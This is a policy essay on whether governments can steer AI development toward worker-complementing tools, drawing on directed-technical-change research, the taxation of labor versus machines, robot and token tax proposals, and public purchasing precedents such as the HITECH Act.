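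Korinek thinks governments should prepare both to steer AI and to redistribute income. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, he recommends steering AI now toward tools that complement workers, partly to allow time to build other ways of sharing income. These include public ownership stakes in AI companies and a "Seed Universal Income," a payment to everyone that would start small and grow automatically as labor's share of the economy's income fell.

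Research on taxing new technology also suggests that steering could be temporary. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) find that a robot tax is worthwhile only until today's routine workers retire. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) finds that short-run technology taxes remain worthwhile even if the government can expand the safety net. But a better safety net reduces what steering can add, so a government that found a cheap and politically durable way to share the income from AI would have less reason to steer for the sake of distribution, even while most people could still earn a good living from work.

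## Has policy changed the direction of a technology before?

Steering can help workers only if inventors respond to policy. The best evidence that they do comes from clean energy, where economists have a detailed theory of directed technical change and decades of patents to test it on.

### Why dirty energy attracts research

In older climate models, technology improved on its own, so the main policy question was how high to set a carbon tax. In the model from *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012), scientists instead choose whether to improve clean machines, such as wind turbines, or dirty ones, such as coal plants, based on which they expect to be more profitable.

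That profit depends on price, which attracts inventors to whatever is scarce, and on market size, which attracts them to whatever people already use. If customers can easily switch between clean and dirty energy, market size matters more. Dirty energy starts out with better technology and more customers, so research goes to it and improves it further.

Slightly simplified from Hémous (2024), in *Green Innovation and Climate Policies*, the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research is

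(1 + *q*) × (1 + τ)^ε × (clean technology / dirty technology)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here *q* is a subsidy for clean research, τ is a tax on dirty energy, ε measures how easily customers switch, and α is the share of income that goes to machines. Scientists choose clean research when the result is above 1. The illustrative table uses two values from the 2012 paper, α = 1/3 and ε = 3. It assumes that clean technology improves by 2 percent a year once all the scientists work on it, while dirty technology does not improve.

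| Clean technology as a share of dirty | Subsidy needed without a tax | Tax needed without a subsidy | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 152 percent | 36 percent | 35 |
| 70 percent | 61 percent | 17 percent | 18 |
| 90 percent | 15 percent | 5 percent | 5 |
| 100 percent | None | None | 0 |

Once clean technology has caught up, profit alone keeps scientists working on it and the government can end the policy. The policy is therefore temporary, though in this example it could last 35 years. If the government does nothing for ten years while dirty technology improves by 2 percent a year, catching up takes 45 years instead of 35.

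Growth is slow in the meantime, because scientists are finding new ways to do what dirty energy already does. In one of the paper's simulations, with a very low discount rate and energy sources that can easily replace each other, a ten-year delay does as much harm as an 8.5 percent cut in consumption.

The model also explains why a carbon tax alone is not enough. In another simulation, the tax would have to start 40 times higher if the government did not also subsidize clean research. Hémous adds that patents reward clean inventors too little. Much of the value of a better solar panel today will come later, from the improved panels other people base on it, whereas most of the value of a better gas turbine comes now, when its inventor can collect it.

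This depends on how easily clean energy can replace dirty energy. If the two are only moderately good substitutes, the government has to intervene permanently. If they are complements, so that people need both, stopping economic growth is the only way in the model to avoid an environmental disaster.

### What fuel prices did to car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the theory on cars in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They counted patents that 3,412 companies and individuals filed between 1986 and 2005, keeping only inventions that their owners had thought worth protecting in Europe, Japan and the United States. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty.

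A recession can change both the world oil price and the total number of patents, so comparing the two would prove little. The economists instead estimated the fuel price each company faced in its own markets, using its earlier patents to judge where those markets were. Toyota depends more on Japanese drivers than General Motors does, so a Japanese fuel tax gives Toyota a stronger reason to change its research.

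Companies facing a 10 percent higher fuel price filed about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. They also tended to keep patenting the kind of technology they had patented before. A 10 percent larger stock of past clean patents was associated with about 3 percent more new clean patents, and a 10 percent larger stock of dirty patents with 5 to 6 percent more new dirty ones. One older statistical method gave a much smaller and uncertain effect on clean patents, but the economists think it is a poor fit for these data because past patents influence later ones.

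In their simulations, the world's stock of clean car patents would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level. With a permanent 10 percent price increase everywhere, this would still happen after 2030. With a 40 percent increase, it would have happened by 2020.

Research subsidies had no detectable effect on patents for clean technologies, which could replace the combustion engine. They did increase patents for more efficient combustion engines, which is what most of the money was for.

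Other studies support the main finding. Hémous cites a study that compared European companies inside and outside the European Union's carbon market and found that the market increased green innovation by 10 percent. Prices can also discourage green research. Hémous and his coauthors found that the US shale gas boom drew research away from green electricity, even though gas pollutes less than the coal it replaced.

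### Do expensive workers lead to more automation?

The same method works for labor, since machine makers sell to factories in many countries. In *Induced Automation Innovation* (2024), Hémous, Olsen and colleagues studied 3,236 firms that patented automation machinery between 1997 and 2011. They searched European patents for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control" to learn which technical categories involve automation. Then they used wage data from 41 countries to estimate what each firm's customers paid their workers.

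When low-skilled labor became 1 percent more expensive for a firm's customers, the firm filed between 2 and 5 percent more automation patents two years later. Higher pay for high-skilled workers had the opposite effect, probably because factories need such workers to run the machines. After Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 made labor cheaper, foreign firms that relied more on the German market filed fewer automation patents.

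The response is large, but one country controls only part of the incentive. The estimates imply that if every country cut the cost of employing low-skilled workers by 3 percent, automation patents would fall by 6 to 15 percent. If the United States acted alone, the fall would be roughly 1 to 3 percent, because it accounted for only about a fifth of the average firm's market. The effect might grow over time, because inventors learn from each other's patents. In a simulation of a worldwide change in relative wages, such learning more than doubled the effect on automation's share of machinery patents.

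A more serious problem for steering is that the same firms' other machinery patents, such as those for saving energy or improving reliability, barely responded to wages. Expensive fuel discouraged dirty cars and encouraged clean ones, but cheap labor seems to have discouraged automation without redirecting much invention toward other machinery. The study covered only machinery, so it can't rule out that inventors turned to helpful tools of other kinds, such as software.

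The results may also not carry over to AI. Because AI can do some of the work of highly paid professionals, raising their pay might encourage automation instead of discouraging it. The researchers call for more work on this question, according to University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*.

Employers can adopt labor-saving technology when a government makes labor scarce, as a much older American policy suggests. The Bracero program brought seasonal Mexican workers to US farms until 1964, when the government ended it, hoping to improve pay and job prospects for American farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on these workers with states that had not. They found no detectable effect on the labor market, even though almost half a million workers were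 excluded. In the 2017 version of the paper, they say that farmers adopted technology that needed less labor and changed what they grew.

California's tomato growers are the best-known example. With the help of public money, researchers at the University of California, Davis had already developed a mechanical harvester and a tomato tough enough to survive it. Within a few years of the end of the bracero program, growers had switched almost completely to machines, which let them do without the program's workers.

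Farmers could respond so quickly because machines like the harvester already existed. Inventing new ones takes longer, but that happened too. San (2023), cited by Hémous and colleagues, found that the loss of Mexican labor led to relatively more innovation for crops that need many workers. A policy that makes workers more expensive in order to help them can therefore encourage employers to replace them with machines.

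### Attempts to design machines for workers

In the 1970s and 1980s, some European governments and unions tried to influence the design of technology directly, rather than changing prices and leaving inventors to decide what to build.

West Germany's federal government started its Humanization of Work program in 1974 and shared with companies the cost of trying out safer equipment, group work and less monotonous assembly. At Volkswagen's engine plant in Salzgitter, small groups assembled whole engines, but the company did not keep the arrangement. The program also paid for robots to take over heavy and dangerous work, and some trade unionists complained that it was subsidizing job cuts. The program lasted until 1989, when the government replaced it with a broader one on work and technology.

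In 1981, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union joined with computer scientists and other researchers to design better tools for newspaper typesetters. Swedish public research funds paid for much of the project, called UTOPIA. Typesetters tried out page layout on paper and plywood mock-ups before suitable computers were available, and the team helped a Swedish state-owned company develop a real system. The system never became a commercial success, and desktop publishing soon let other people do much of the typesetters' work. But designers around the world still use versions of the project's method under the name participatory design.

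In 1976, union representatives at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer that was cutting jobs, proposed about 150 products that its workers could make instead of weapons parts, including heat pumps, kidney machines and a bus that could also run on rails. The workers wrote the Lucas Plan themselves. It had no government backing, and management rejected it. Supporters built a few prototypes, including the bus, with help from colleges and charities. In the 1980s the Greater London Council funded workshops inspired by the plan, but Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the council in 1986.

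UTOPIA shows that workers can contribute to the design of a technology that doesn't exist yet. These projects had enough ideas, but they lacked a customer who would keep buying the result after the project ended. A grant for a prototype runs out, while a higher fuel price gives car makers a reason to sell electric cars every year. But these were small projects competing with whole industries, so they provide little evidence about what a large and lasting program could do.

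The historian David Noble thought that the US Air Force had pushed machine tools in the wrong direction. In the late 1940s, companies were working on two ways to automate metal cutting. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer wrote the instructions in an office. The Air Force paid for research on numerical control at MIT and, in the 1950s, bought more than a hundred of the machines for its contractors. Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that numerical control won largely because managers wanted to take control of the work away from machinists.

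Noble's critics have a good technical objection. Aircraft makers needed wing parts with complicated curves that no machinist could cut accurately by hand, so there was often no manual work to record. Numerical control also didn't determine who would write the programs. When Hartmann, Nicholas, Sorge and Warner compared British and West German factories in 1983, they found that German firms gave more of the programming to workers on the shop floor. Noble's case is therefore much stronger evidence that a big buyer can sustain an expensive technology through its early years than that the rejected machine would have been better for workers. US subsidies later sustained electronic health records in the same way.

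### What happened to the telephone operators

The automation of telephone switching, which nobody steered, gives some idea of what is at stake. In the early 20th century, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. It converted cities at different times, so the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could compare places that had lost these jobs with places that still had them.

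Ten years after the switch, women who had been operators when it happened were less likely to be working than similar women in other cities, and those who had found new jobs tended to be in lower-paid occupations. Young women who entered the labor market after the switch were about as likely to have a job as young women had been before it, because they found work as secretaries, in restaurants and elsewhere. EIG's *AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group that opposes steering, adds that their wages were not significantly lower.

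People who entered the workforce later found other work, though no one had aimed technology at creating it. But this adjustment happened between generations and did little for the women who lost their jobs. Steering research would hardly have helped them either, because the switches already existed and new kinds of work take years to develop. They needed a slower changeover or help moving to comparable jobs.

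The later entrants may also have been lucky, because offices were hiring many young women at the time and the switches replaced only one occupation. If AI automated secretarial and customer service work at the same time as the next generation's equivalent of telephone work, that generation might have fewer other jobs to turn to.

### Why work is harder to price than carbon

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a truck or a power plant. A government can therefore tax carbon without knowing which technology will replace fossil fuels. When fuel prices rose, companies could choose among batteries, hybrids and hydrogen, so officials didn't have to.

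Worker replacement has no unit that an official could simply count and tax. Suppose a company with 100 employees buys an AI system and has 90 employees a year later. The system may have replaced ten people, or the company may have lost a big customer. If the company still has 100 employees, it may have replaced nobody, or it may have canceled plans to hire 20 more. To tax the replacement, an official would have to know how many people the company would have employed without the system. Even that number would not measure the harm, which also depends on the size of the worker rents lost.

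AI tools are also harder to classify than engines. Aghion and colleagues could class electric motors as clean and combustion engines as dirty, though fuel-saving engines fell in between. Most AI tools fall in between. If diagnostic software hurt doctors but helped nurses, for example, there would be a case for both taxing and subsidizing it.

A temporary subsidy also seems less likely to be enough for workplace technology. It would have a lasting effect only if research were stuck in the wrong field, and Acemoglu's estimates for industrial automation suggest that research there is not stuck. If the same is true of AI, inventors would gradually return to their old mix of research once the subsidy ended, so the government would have to keep paying to maintain the change.

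Redirecting technology is harder for a country that acts alone. In Hémous's model, when only some countries tax carbon, factories move to the others, inventors there develop more dirty technology, and total emissions can rise. His preferred remedy combines subsidies for clean technology with a tax on trade. AI software crosses borders more easily than steel, so a country that discouraged its own developers from building automation tools might end up importing them.

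The cost of employing people is the closest thing to a carbon price in this field. Governments already measure and tax it, and they can change it without classifying any technology. Machine makers respond to it strongly, inventing less automation when labor is cheaper, but the evidence so far doesn't show that cheaper labor leads anyone to invent better tools for workers.

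## Would different taxes lead employers to automate less?

Taxes add to the cost of labor. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on work, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). A company that replaces an employee with a machine avoids most of these taxes, so it may automate a job even if the machine would cost more than the employee without taxes on either.

### How taxes change the price of a worker and a machine

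An effective tax rate combines many taxes and deductions into one number. For labor, it is the share of an employer's spending on a worker that the worker does not receive. For a machine, it is the share of the investment's return that goes to taxes over the machine's life.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, put the US tax rate on labor at 25.5 percent. This rate consists mainly of the 15.3 percent payroll tax, which employers and employees share, and an average income tax of about 10 percent. It rises to 33.5 percent if one counts the public benefits that people lose when they take a job.

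The tax rate on a machine depends largely on how soon the company can deduct its price from taxable profit. Suppose a machine costs $100, brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless. If the profit tax is 21 percent and the company can deduct the whole price at once, the deduction saves it $21, so it spends only $79 of its own money. It later keeps 79 percent of the $110, or $86.90. That is a 10 percent return on $79, the same as without the tax. An immediate deduction, called full expensing, removes the company's tax on an ordinary return, though shareholders may still owe tax on their dividends.

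Borrowing lowers the rate further, because companies deduct the interest and many lenders, such as retirement accounts, pay no tax on it. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the rate on corporate equipment at 9.3 percent if shareholders provide the money and at minus 21.2 percent, which is a subsidy, if the company borrows it.

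Suppose a worker will do a job for $50,000 a year after tax, and a $250,000 machine could do it instead. The machine loses 15 percent of its value each year and investors want a 5 percent return after tax, so without taxes it would also cost $50,000 a year. The table applies the rates from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo to this example to show how they affect the employer's choice.

| Tax system | Rate on labor | Rate on equipment | Yearly cost of worker | Yearly cost of machine |
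|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 0 | 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2000 | 25.5% | 20% | $67,100 | $53,100 |
| 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | $67,100 | $51,400 |
| After the 2017 tax cuts | 25.5% | 5% | $67,100 | $50,700 |

Under the taxes of the 2010s, the employer would choose the machine even if it cost $325,000. Society would use $65,000 of machinery a year to replace work that the worker would be willing to do for $50,000.

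Most of the gap comes from taxes on labor. The cuts in equipment taxes since 2000 account for only about $2,500 of it, because the labor tax applies to all of the worker's pay, while the equipment tax applies only to the investor's return. The example assumes that the employer bears the whole labor tax. The gap is smaller if workers bear some of it by accepting lower take-home pay.

Under full expensing, the profit tax treats machines much as it already treats wages, because a company deducts both when it spends the money. ITEP, a tax research group, illustrates the bias with a misleading example, in which a company deducts a $500,000 machine immediately but deducts $500,000 of wages over ten years. The company also pays those wages over ten years. The remaining bias comes from payroll and income taxes on workers and from the deduction for interest.

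This matters for AI because many employers rent it. A company that pays a monthly fee for an AI service deducts the fee as it would a salary, but owes no payroll tax on the fee. Full expensing helps such a company only if the owners of the data centers pass on their own tax savings.

### What the 2025 act changed

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made full expensing permanent for equipment and software. Under the previous law, companies could expense 40 percent of the cost in 2025 and nothing from 2027. The act also loosened a limit on interest deductions and restored the immediate deduction for research, which includes developing software in-house. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how much this lowered the rates on corporate investment:

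| Investment | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Software bought ready-made | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |

These levels are not comparable with the 2020 estimates, which use a different method, but the direction is clear. The act did not lower the payroll tax rate, so the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on machines widened. Software had the larger tax reduction, and a company that develops AI in the United States now receives a big subsidy for its research.

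The effect on employers' decisions is probably modest. In the illustration above, the new equipment rate would lower the machine's yearly cost from about $51,500 to $50,400. The Congressional Research Service finds a similar fall of 2.3 percent in the cost of using business capital overall, and expects it to raise investment by about 1.4 percent.

The same estimates put the rate on training useful only within one company at 1.8 percent, equal to the rate on software. Employers can deduct both immediately. The Mercatus Center argues that other rules still restrict tax breaks for education and retraining. If so, the rules may discourage workers from moving into a new occupation more than from training for an existing job.

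### How much would reform reduce automation?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo used a model to estimate what better taxes would do. The model ranks tasks by how much better people are at them than machines. In it, employers automate tasks up to the point where people and machines cost the same, and taxes change where that point falls.

The best tax rates in the model depend on how strongly people respond to them. If a 1 percent increase in the after-tax return leads people to supply only a little more capital, the government can tax capital without losing much investment. The economists assume that such an increase raises the supply of capital by 0.65 percent and the supply of labor by 0.7 percent. They also assume worker rents (pay above the minimum workers would accept) of 15 percent, which makes employment too low even without taxes. Under these assumptions, the best tax rate is lower for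 labor than for capital.

| Reform | Labor tax | Capital tax | Change in employment | Change in labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best labor and capital taxes | 18.2% | 26.7% | +4.0% | +0.8 points |
| Automation tax of 10.2% alone | 25.5% | 10% | +1.1% | +1.9 points |
| Automation tax of 13.1% with a small cut in labor tax | 24.9% | 10% | +2.0% | +2.5 points |

The best taxes would reduce the range of automated tasks by about 4 percent. An automation tax alone would reduce it by 3.3 percent but would raise employment far less. Most of the extra jobs under the best taxes therefore seem to come from cheaper labor, which leads employers to hire more people for work that machines would not do anyway. The benefit to society would equal a 0.38 percent rise in consumption, which is small compared with the gain in jobs.

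The automation tax in the model is narrower than a tax on all robots because it applies only to tasks where people still have a considerable advantage over machines. Under the tax, an employer would automate such a task only if the machine cut costs by more than about 10 percent. The machines it deters would save little, so the economy loses little without them. The government might also cut taxes on machines that do jobs people do badly.

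In the model, the capital tax cuts that Congress chose between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1 percent, at a cost of about $163,000 per job. Spending the same money on lower labor taxes would have raised employment by 3.6 percent, at about $46,000 per job.

### Is capital really taxed too lightly?

These results depend heavily on how much capital people supply when taxes change. *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”* (Zwick, 2020) cites research on earlier tax breaks for equipment that found responses of 6 to 14 percent, roughly ten or more times what the model assumes. In a discussion published with the paper, Robert Hall said that if the response were unlimited, the best capital tax would be about 10 percent, the rate companies were already paying in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the better studies find a response of about 0.7 percent, though he acknowledged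 great uncertainty.

Capital markets have problems too. Lenders may turn down a promising company because they cannot judge its plans. When the economists assumed that capital markets were as distorted as labor markets, their estimate of the gains from reform fell by about half.

Zwick also doubts that bonus depreciation, the US rule that allows expensing, could have affected automation much. It lets companies take their deductions earlier without increasing the total, which is worth little when interest rates are low. He cites studies that found that, after Congress introduced it, companies that bought more equipment increased their total pay, and counties with more companies that could benefit gained jobs or at least lost none. One study found that such companies hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

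This counts against the claim that tax breaks for machines destroy jobs. But a comparison of counties can miss losses elsewhere in the country, and much of the equipment probably had nothing to do with replacing people. At the same discussion, Olivier Blanchard was disappointed that the paper offered no direct evidence on whether countries or industries with lower taxes on machines automate more. Without that evidence, the estimate of how much taxes affect automation still comes from a simulation.

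### When economists would tax robots

The theoretical case for a robot tax depends on what a government cannot achieve with other taxes and transfers. Four studies make different assumptions about this and reach very different conclusions.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles assume that older routine workers can no longer change occupation, while young people can still choose what to learn. The income tax cannot single out the older workers, so a robot tax protects their wages. A permanent tax would also encourage young people to train for routine work, which is one reason the best tax falls to zero once the older workers retire.

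Costinot and Werning make fewer assumptions about how the economy works. Their formula uses the measured effects of robots on wages at different points of the pay scale. In their US application, the best tax on robots is between 1 and 3.7 percent. It is small because the government redistributes mostly through the income tax. They show that the tax may need to fall as automation spreads and inequality grows.

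In Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, robots replace routine workers, who are mostly in the middle of the pay scale. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between them and well-paid professionals but widens the gap between them and poorly paid manual workers. In principle, the government might therefore want to subsidize robots. For the United States, Thuemmel finds that a small tax is best, but the welfare gain is tiny and almost disappears as robots get cheaper.

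Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi find a much larger benefit in *Inefficient Automation*. They assume that displaced workers take a long time to find new work and cannot borrow enough to live on while they look. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. Slowing automation gives workers time to adjust, and in one version of the paper it raises welfare by about 4 percent. Some of the gain remains even with generous social insurance.

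| Study | Why tax automation? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles | Older routine workers cannot retrain | Temporary tax |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots increase wage inequality | Tax of 1 to 3.7 percent |
| Thuemmel | Income tax discourages work | Small tax, tiny gain |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | Slower automation, gain of about 4 percent |

The first three studies give the robot tax a minor role because a well-designed income tax can already do a lot. Beraja and Zorzi find a larger gain because they focus on the years just after people lose their jobs, when help often falls short. None of the four provides much support for a high, permanent tax. Their strongest common argument is for slowing a sudden change more than for redirecting it.

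### Robots, tokens and accountants

A robot tax needs a definition of a robot. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). One machine with six arms could replace the same people as six machines with one arm each. AI agents are even harder to count, because a company can split one agent into many or merge many into one.

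Companies would also relabel their equipment as something else to avoid the tax. Bonus depreciation encourages the opposite, and Zwick notes that it has created an industry of consultants who reclassify parts of buildings as equipment so that clients can deduct them sooner. Lawrence Katz raised the same concern about the narrower automation tax, since even two software programs in the same tax category may have opposite effects on workers. Acemoglu accepted that whether that tax was practical needed more thought.

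A token tax avoids some of these problems. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and AI companies already count them to bill customers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on AI model use at the point of sale. Because the tax could be based on where the customer is, an AI company would gain little by moving its servers abroad.

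But tokens measure computation, which has no fixed relation to lost jobs. A nurse who asks an AI system about a rare disease may use more tokens than a program that replaces a receptionist. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* makes this objection to taxes on computing power, since AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes helps them. A tax on all AI use makes both kinds of tool more expensive without favoring the ones that help workers.

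A small tax also wouldn't stop the most profitable automation. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, reports in *Tax the Bots* that Dario Amodei has suggested a token tax of 3 percent of revenue. Suppose an AI service costs $10,000 a year and replaces the worker who costs $67,100. The tax adds $300, and the employer still saves more than $56,000. If the service cost $65,500, the same tax would make the worker cheaper. A low tax on AI would therefore mainly discourage uses that barely save money. These include so-so automation, which the tax's supporters might want to discourage, but also some helpful tools.

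Relocation is a greater risk if a country taxes the machines or data centers within its borders. Tax Foundation authors quoted by Thomson Reuters warn that removing tax breaks for US data centers could drive investment overseas. Employers in other industries could lose orders to foreign competitors that automate freely. Katz cites a French study in which automation increased employment in industries facing international competition, but not in others. A tax meant to protect factory jobs might therefore eliminate some of them.

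### Equal treatment instead of a special tax

A government that taxed labor and capital more equally would not have to define robots. It could spread the deductions for equipment over more years, limit the deduction for interest or cut payroll taxes. Acemoglu recommended less generous tax treatment of capital and lower payroll taxes if an automation tax proved impractical.

In the illustration, cutting the labor rate from 25.5 to 18.2 percent would reduce the worker's yearly cost by about $6,000, while raising the equipment rate from 10 to 26.7 percent would add only about $3,200 to the machine's. Lower labor taxes would therefore do more to close the gap, but payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, so the government would have to replace the lost revenue. Higher taxes on capital could provide some of it.

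Opponents reject the second half of that bargain. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Adam Michel disputes that the tax system undertaxes capital relative to labor and warns against taxing capital to save jobs. Kilander and Morris (2026), in *The Pro-Growth Tax Reform Hidden Inside a Fiscal Trainwreck*, also defend full expensing. They call the 2025 act regressive and irresponsible but expect this provision to increase growth. If they are right, workers may gain from the additional investment. A payroll tax cut funded another way would avoid this dispute and also reward employers who buy tools that help their staff, since those employers keep more people on the payroll.

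South Korea took a small step toward equal treatment. Until 2017, companies could subtract 3 to 7 percent of their investment in automation equipment from their taxes. The government then reduced the credit by up to two percentage points. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, though it only made a subsidy smaller. Several years later, South Korea still had more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than any other country. The cut may have had some effect, but such a small change was unlikely to have a large one.

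### What lawmakers have done

The most important US measure in force is the 2025 act's full expensing, which favors machines. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* puts its cost at about $363 billion over ten years. States can leave federal deductions out of their own taxes. Idaho adopted much of the 2025 act but not bonus depreciation or the immediate deduction for research, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Spending Punt, AI Taxes, And Audit Immunity*.

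Some places already tax business software. Maryland has applied a 3 percent sales tax to data and information technology services since July 2025, and Chicago taxes companies' use of cloud software. Both taxes can make AI more expensive for employers, but they exist to raise money and apply whether the AI helps workers or replaces them.

Congress has not enacted a tax on AI use. The most detailed proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026. According to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care.

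Casar's office says the tax would help cancel out the tax break for automating a job, so the bill is partly an attempt to steer AI toward workers. But it taxes commercial AI models regardless of what customers do with them. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself, by contrast, would owe the tax only if it used the model to cut workforce costs. This condition targets the harm more precisely, but it brings back the problem of measuring whether AI has replaced workers.

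Other proposals are further from becoming usable taxes on automation. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed ending full deductions for equipment and adding excise taxes on automation technology, according to the Tax Foundation. Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden want to deny bonus depreciation to businesses that control AI data centers. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly's fund would use taxes on technology companies to help with job losses.

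Funds like Kelly's redistribute the gains from AI, but taxing profits might not raise enough money for this at first. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* finds a similar problem even for a profitable monopoly. Early in the spread of AI, the monopoly's profits grow more slowly than displaced workers' losses, so the government would also have to tax workers whose pay AI has raised.

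Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, recommend distinguishing AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce other things. Taxing only the first kind would be consistent with Diamond and Mirrlees's case against taxing what firms sell to each other, but it would leave employers just as free to replace workers. A government that wants employers to automate less has to make workers cheaper relative to machines, and the simplest way is to tax work less.

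## How could governments influence what AI developers build?

Lower taxes on work would make automation less attractive to employers, but developers would still need to build a better alternative. Governments are large enough customers in health care and education to ask for one. Public insurance programs, mainly Medicare for older people and Medicaid for people with low incomes, paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion the United States spent on health care in 2023, or 43 percent. Public money also covers 92 percent of school spending. Acemoglu and colleagues want agencies to set goals for AI in both sectors and buy tools that meet them. They also suggest that Medicare and Medicaid could pay for care that nurse practitioners and other non-physicians provide with the help of AI.

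### When Washington paid for electronic records

Proponents cite as a precedent the HITECH Act of 2009, which paid hospitals and doctors to use electronic health records and later penalized those that didn't. Hospitals received $21.8 billion and office-based providers $16.2 billion, according to *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020). In less than a decade, the share of hospitals with electronic records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent.

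That comparison overstates the program's success because it uses a stricter definition at the start than at the end. The starting figure counts only hospitals with all ten features of a "basic" system. Everson and colleagues found that the median hospital already had six of the ten in 2008, and that 73 percent of hospitals had at least begun adopting electronic records. By the strict definition, adoption rose from 9.4 percent in 2008 to 83.8 percent in 2015, according to MeriTalk's *nearly all hospitals have electronic health records study finds*. The "nearly all" refers to the 96 percent that had a government-certified system.

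The payments still made a large difference. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones. University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the program and 14.2 points a year after it began. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The difference between these two changes suggests that the money added nearly 8 points a year. The ineligible hospitals were mostly specialized ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, so they are an imperfect comparison.

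Electronic records had a less favorable effect on clinicians' work. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) studied 200,081 US physicians who used one company's software. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the physicians spent 5.8 hours working in the record, including about 2.5 hours outside clinic hours. Paper records took time too, so not all of this is extra work. *The impact of eHealth use on general practice workload*, a review of earlier research, found that 62 percent of the reported effects of electronic records were increases in workload and 26 percent were reductions. The review counted effects without measuring their size, but few people would say the records have succeeded in saving labor.

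Part of the trouble may be how Americans pay for health care. *Transforming Health Care With Artificial Intelligence* reports that US physicians write notes four times as long as those in other countries, and that the design of the records often puts billing ahead of care. Doctors abroad also use electronic records, so the software alone can't explain the long notes. HITECH shows that public money can spread a technology quickly. But the government paid for adoption and specified features, and no payment depended on whether the records improved anyone's work.

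### Paying for care that uses AI

Medicare already pays nurse practitioners, usually at 85 percent of the physician rate. It could steer AI development by also paying them for services they can perform safely only with an approved AI tool. Clinics would then have a reason to buy these tools and give nurse practitioners the work, and developers would have a reason to build the tools.

Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, has tried something similar for high blood pressure. Patients measure their blood pressure at home, and staff without medical licenses, supervised by pharmacists, use an algorithm to guide their care. The program showed promise but was hard to expand, partly because no insurer paid for it sustainably, according to *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report on a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held with insurers, hospitals and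 developers. A better payment rule might in this case have created a market for such programs.

But payment alone may not be enough. Many states limit what nurse practitioners can do without a physician, and the American Medical Association has for decades resisted loosening these limits. A clinic also deals with several insurers, so it is unlikely to reorganize its work for Medicare patients alone. Even among organizations that profit from keeping patients healthy, only a third of the 276 surveyed had adopted digital technology for a major chronic condition.

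Most US insurers pay for each visit or procedure, so it is risky for a clinic to buy a tool that reduces visits. Helpful tools can also create unpaid work. One clinician at a workshop complained that assistive AI "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians," who have to review its recommendations between appointments. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals have therefore tended to buy AI for administrative tasks, where the savings are more certain.

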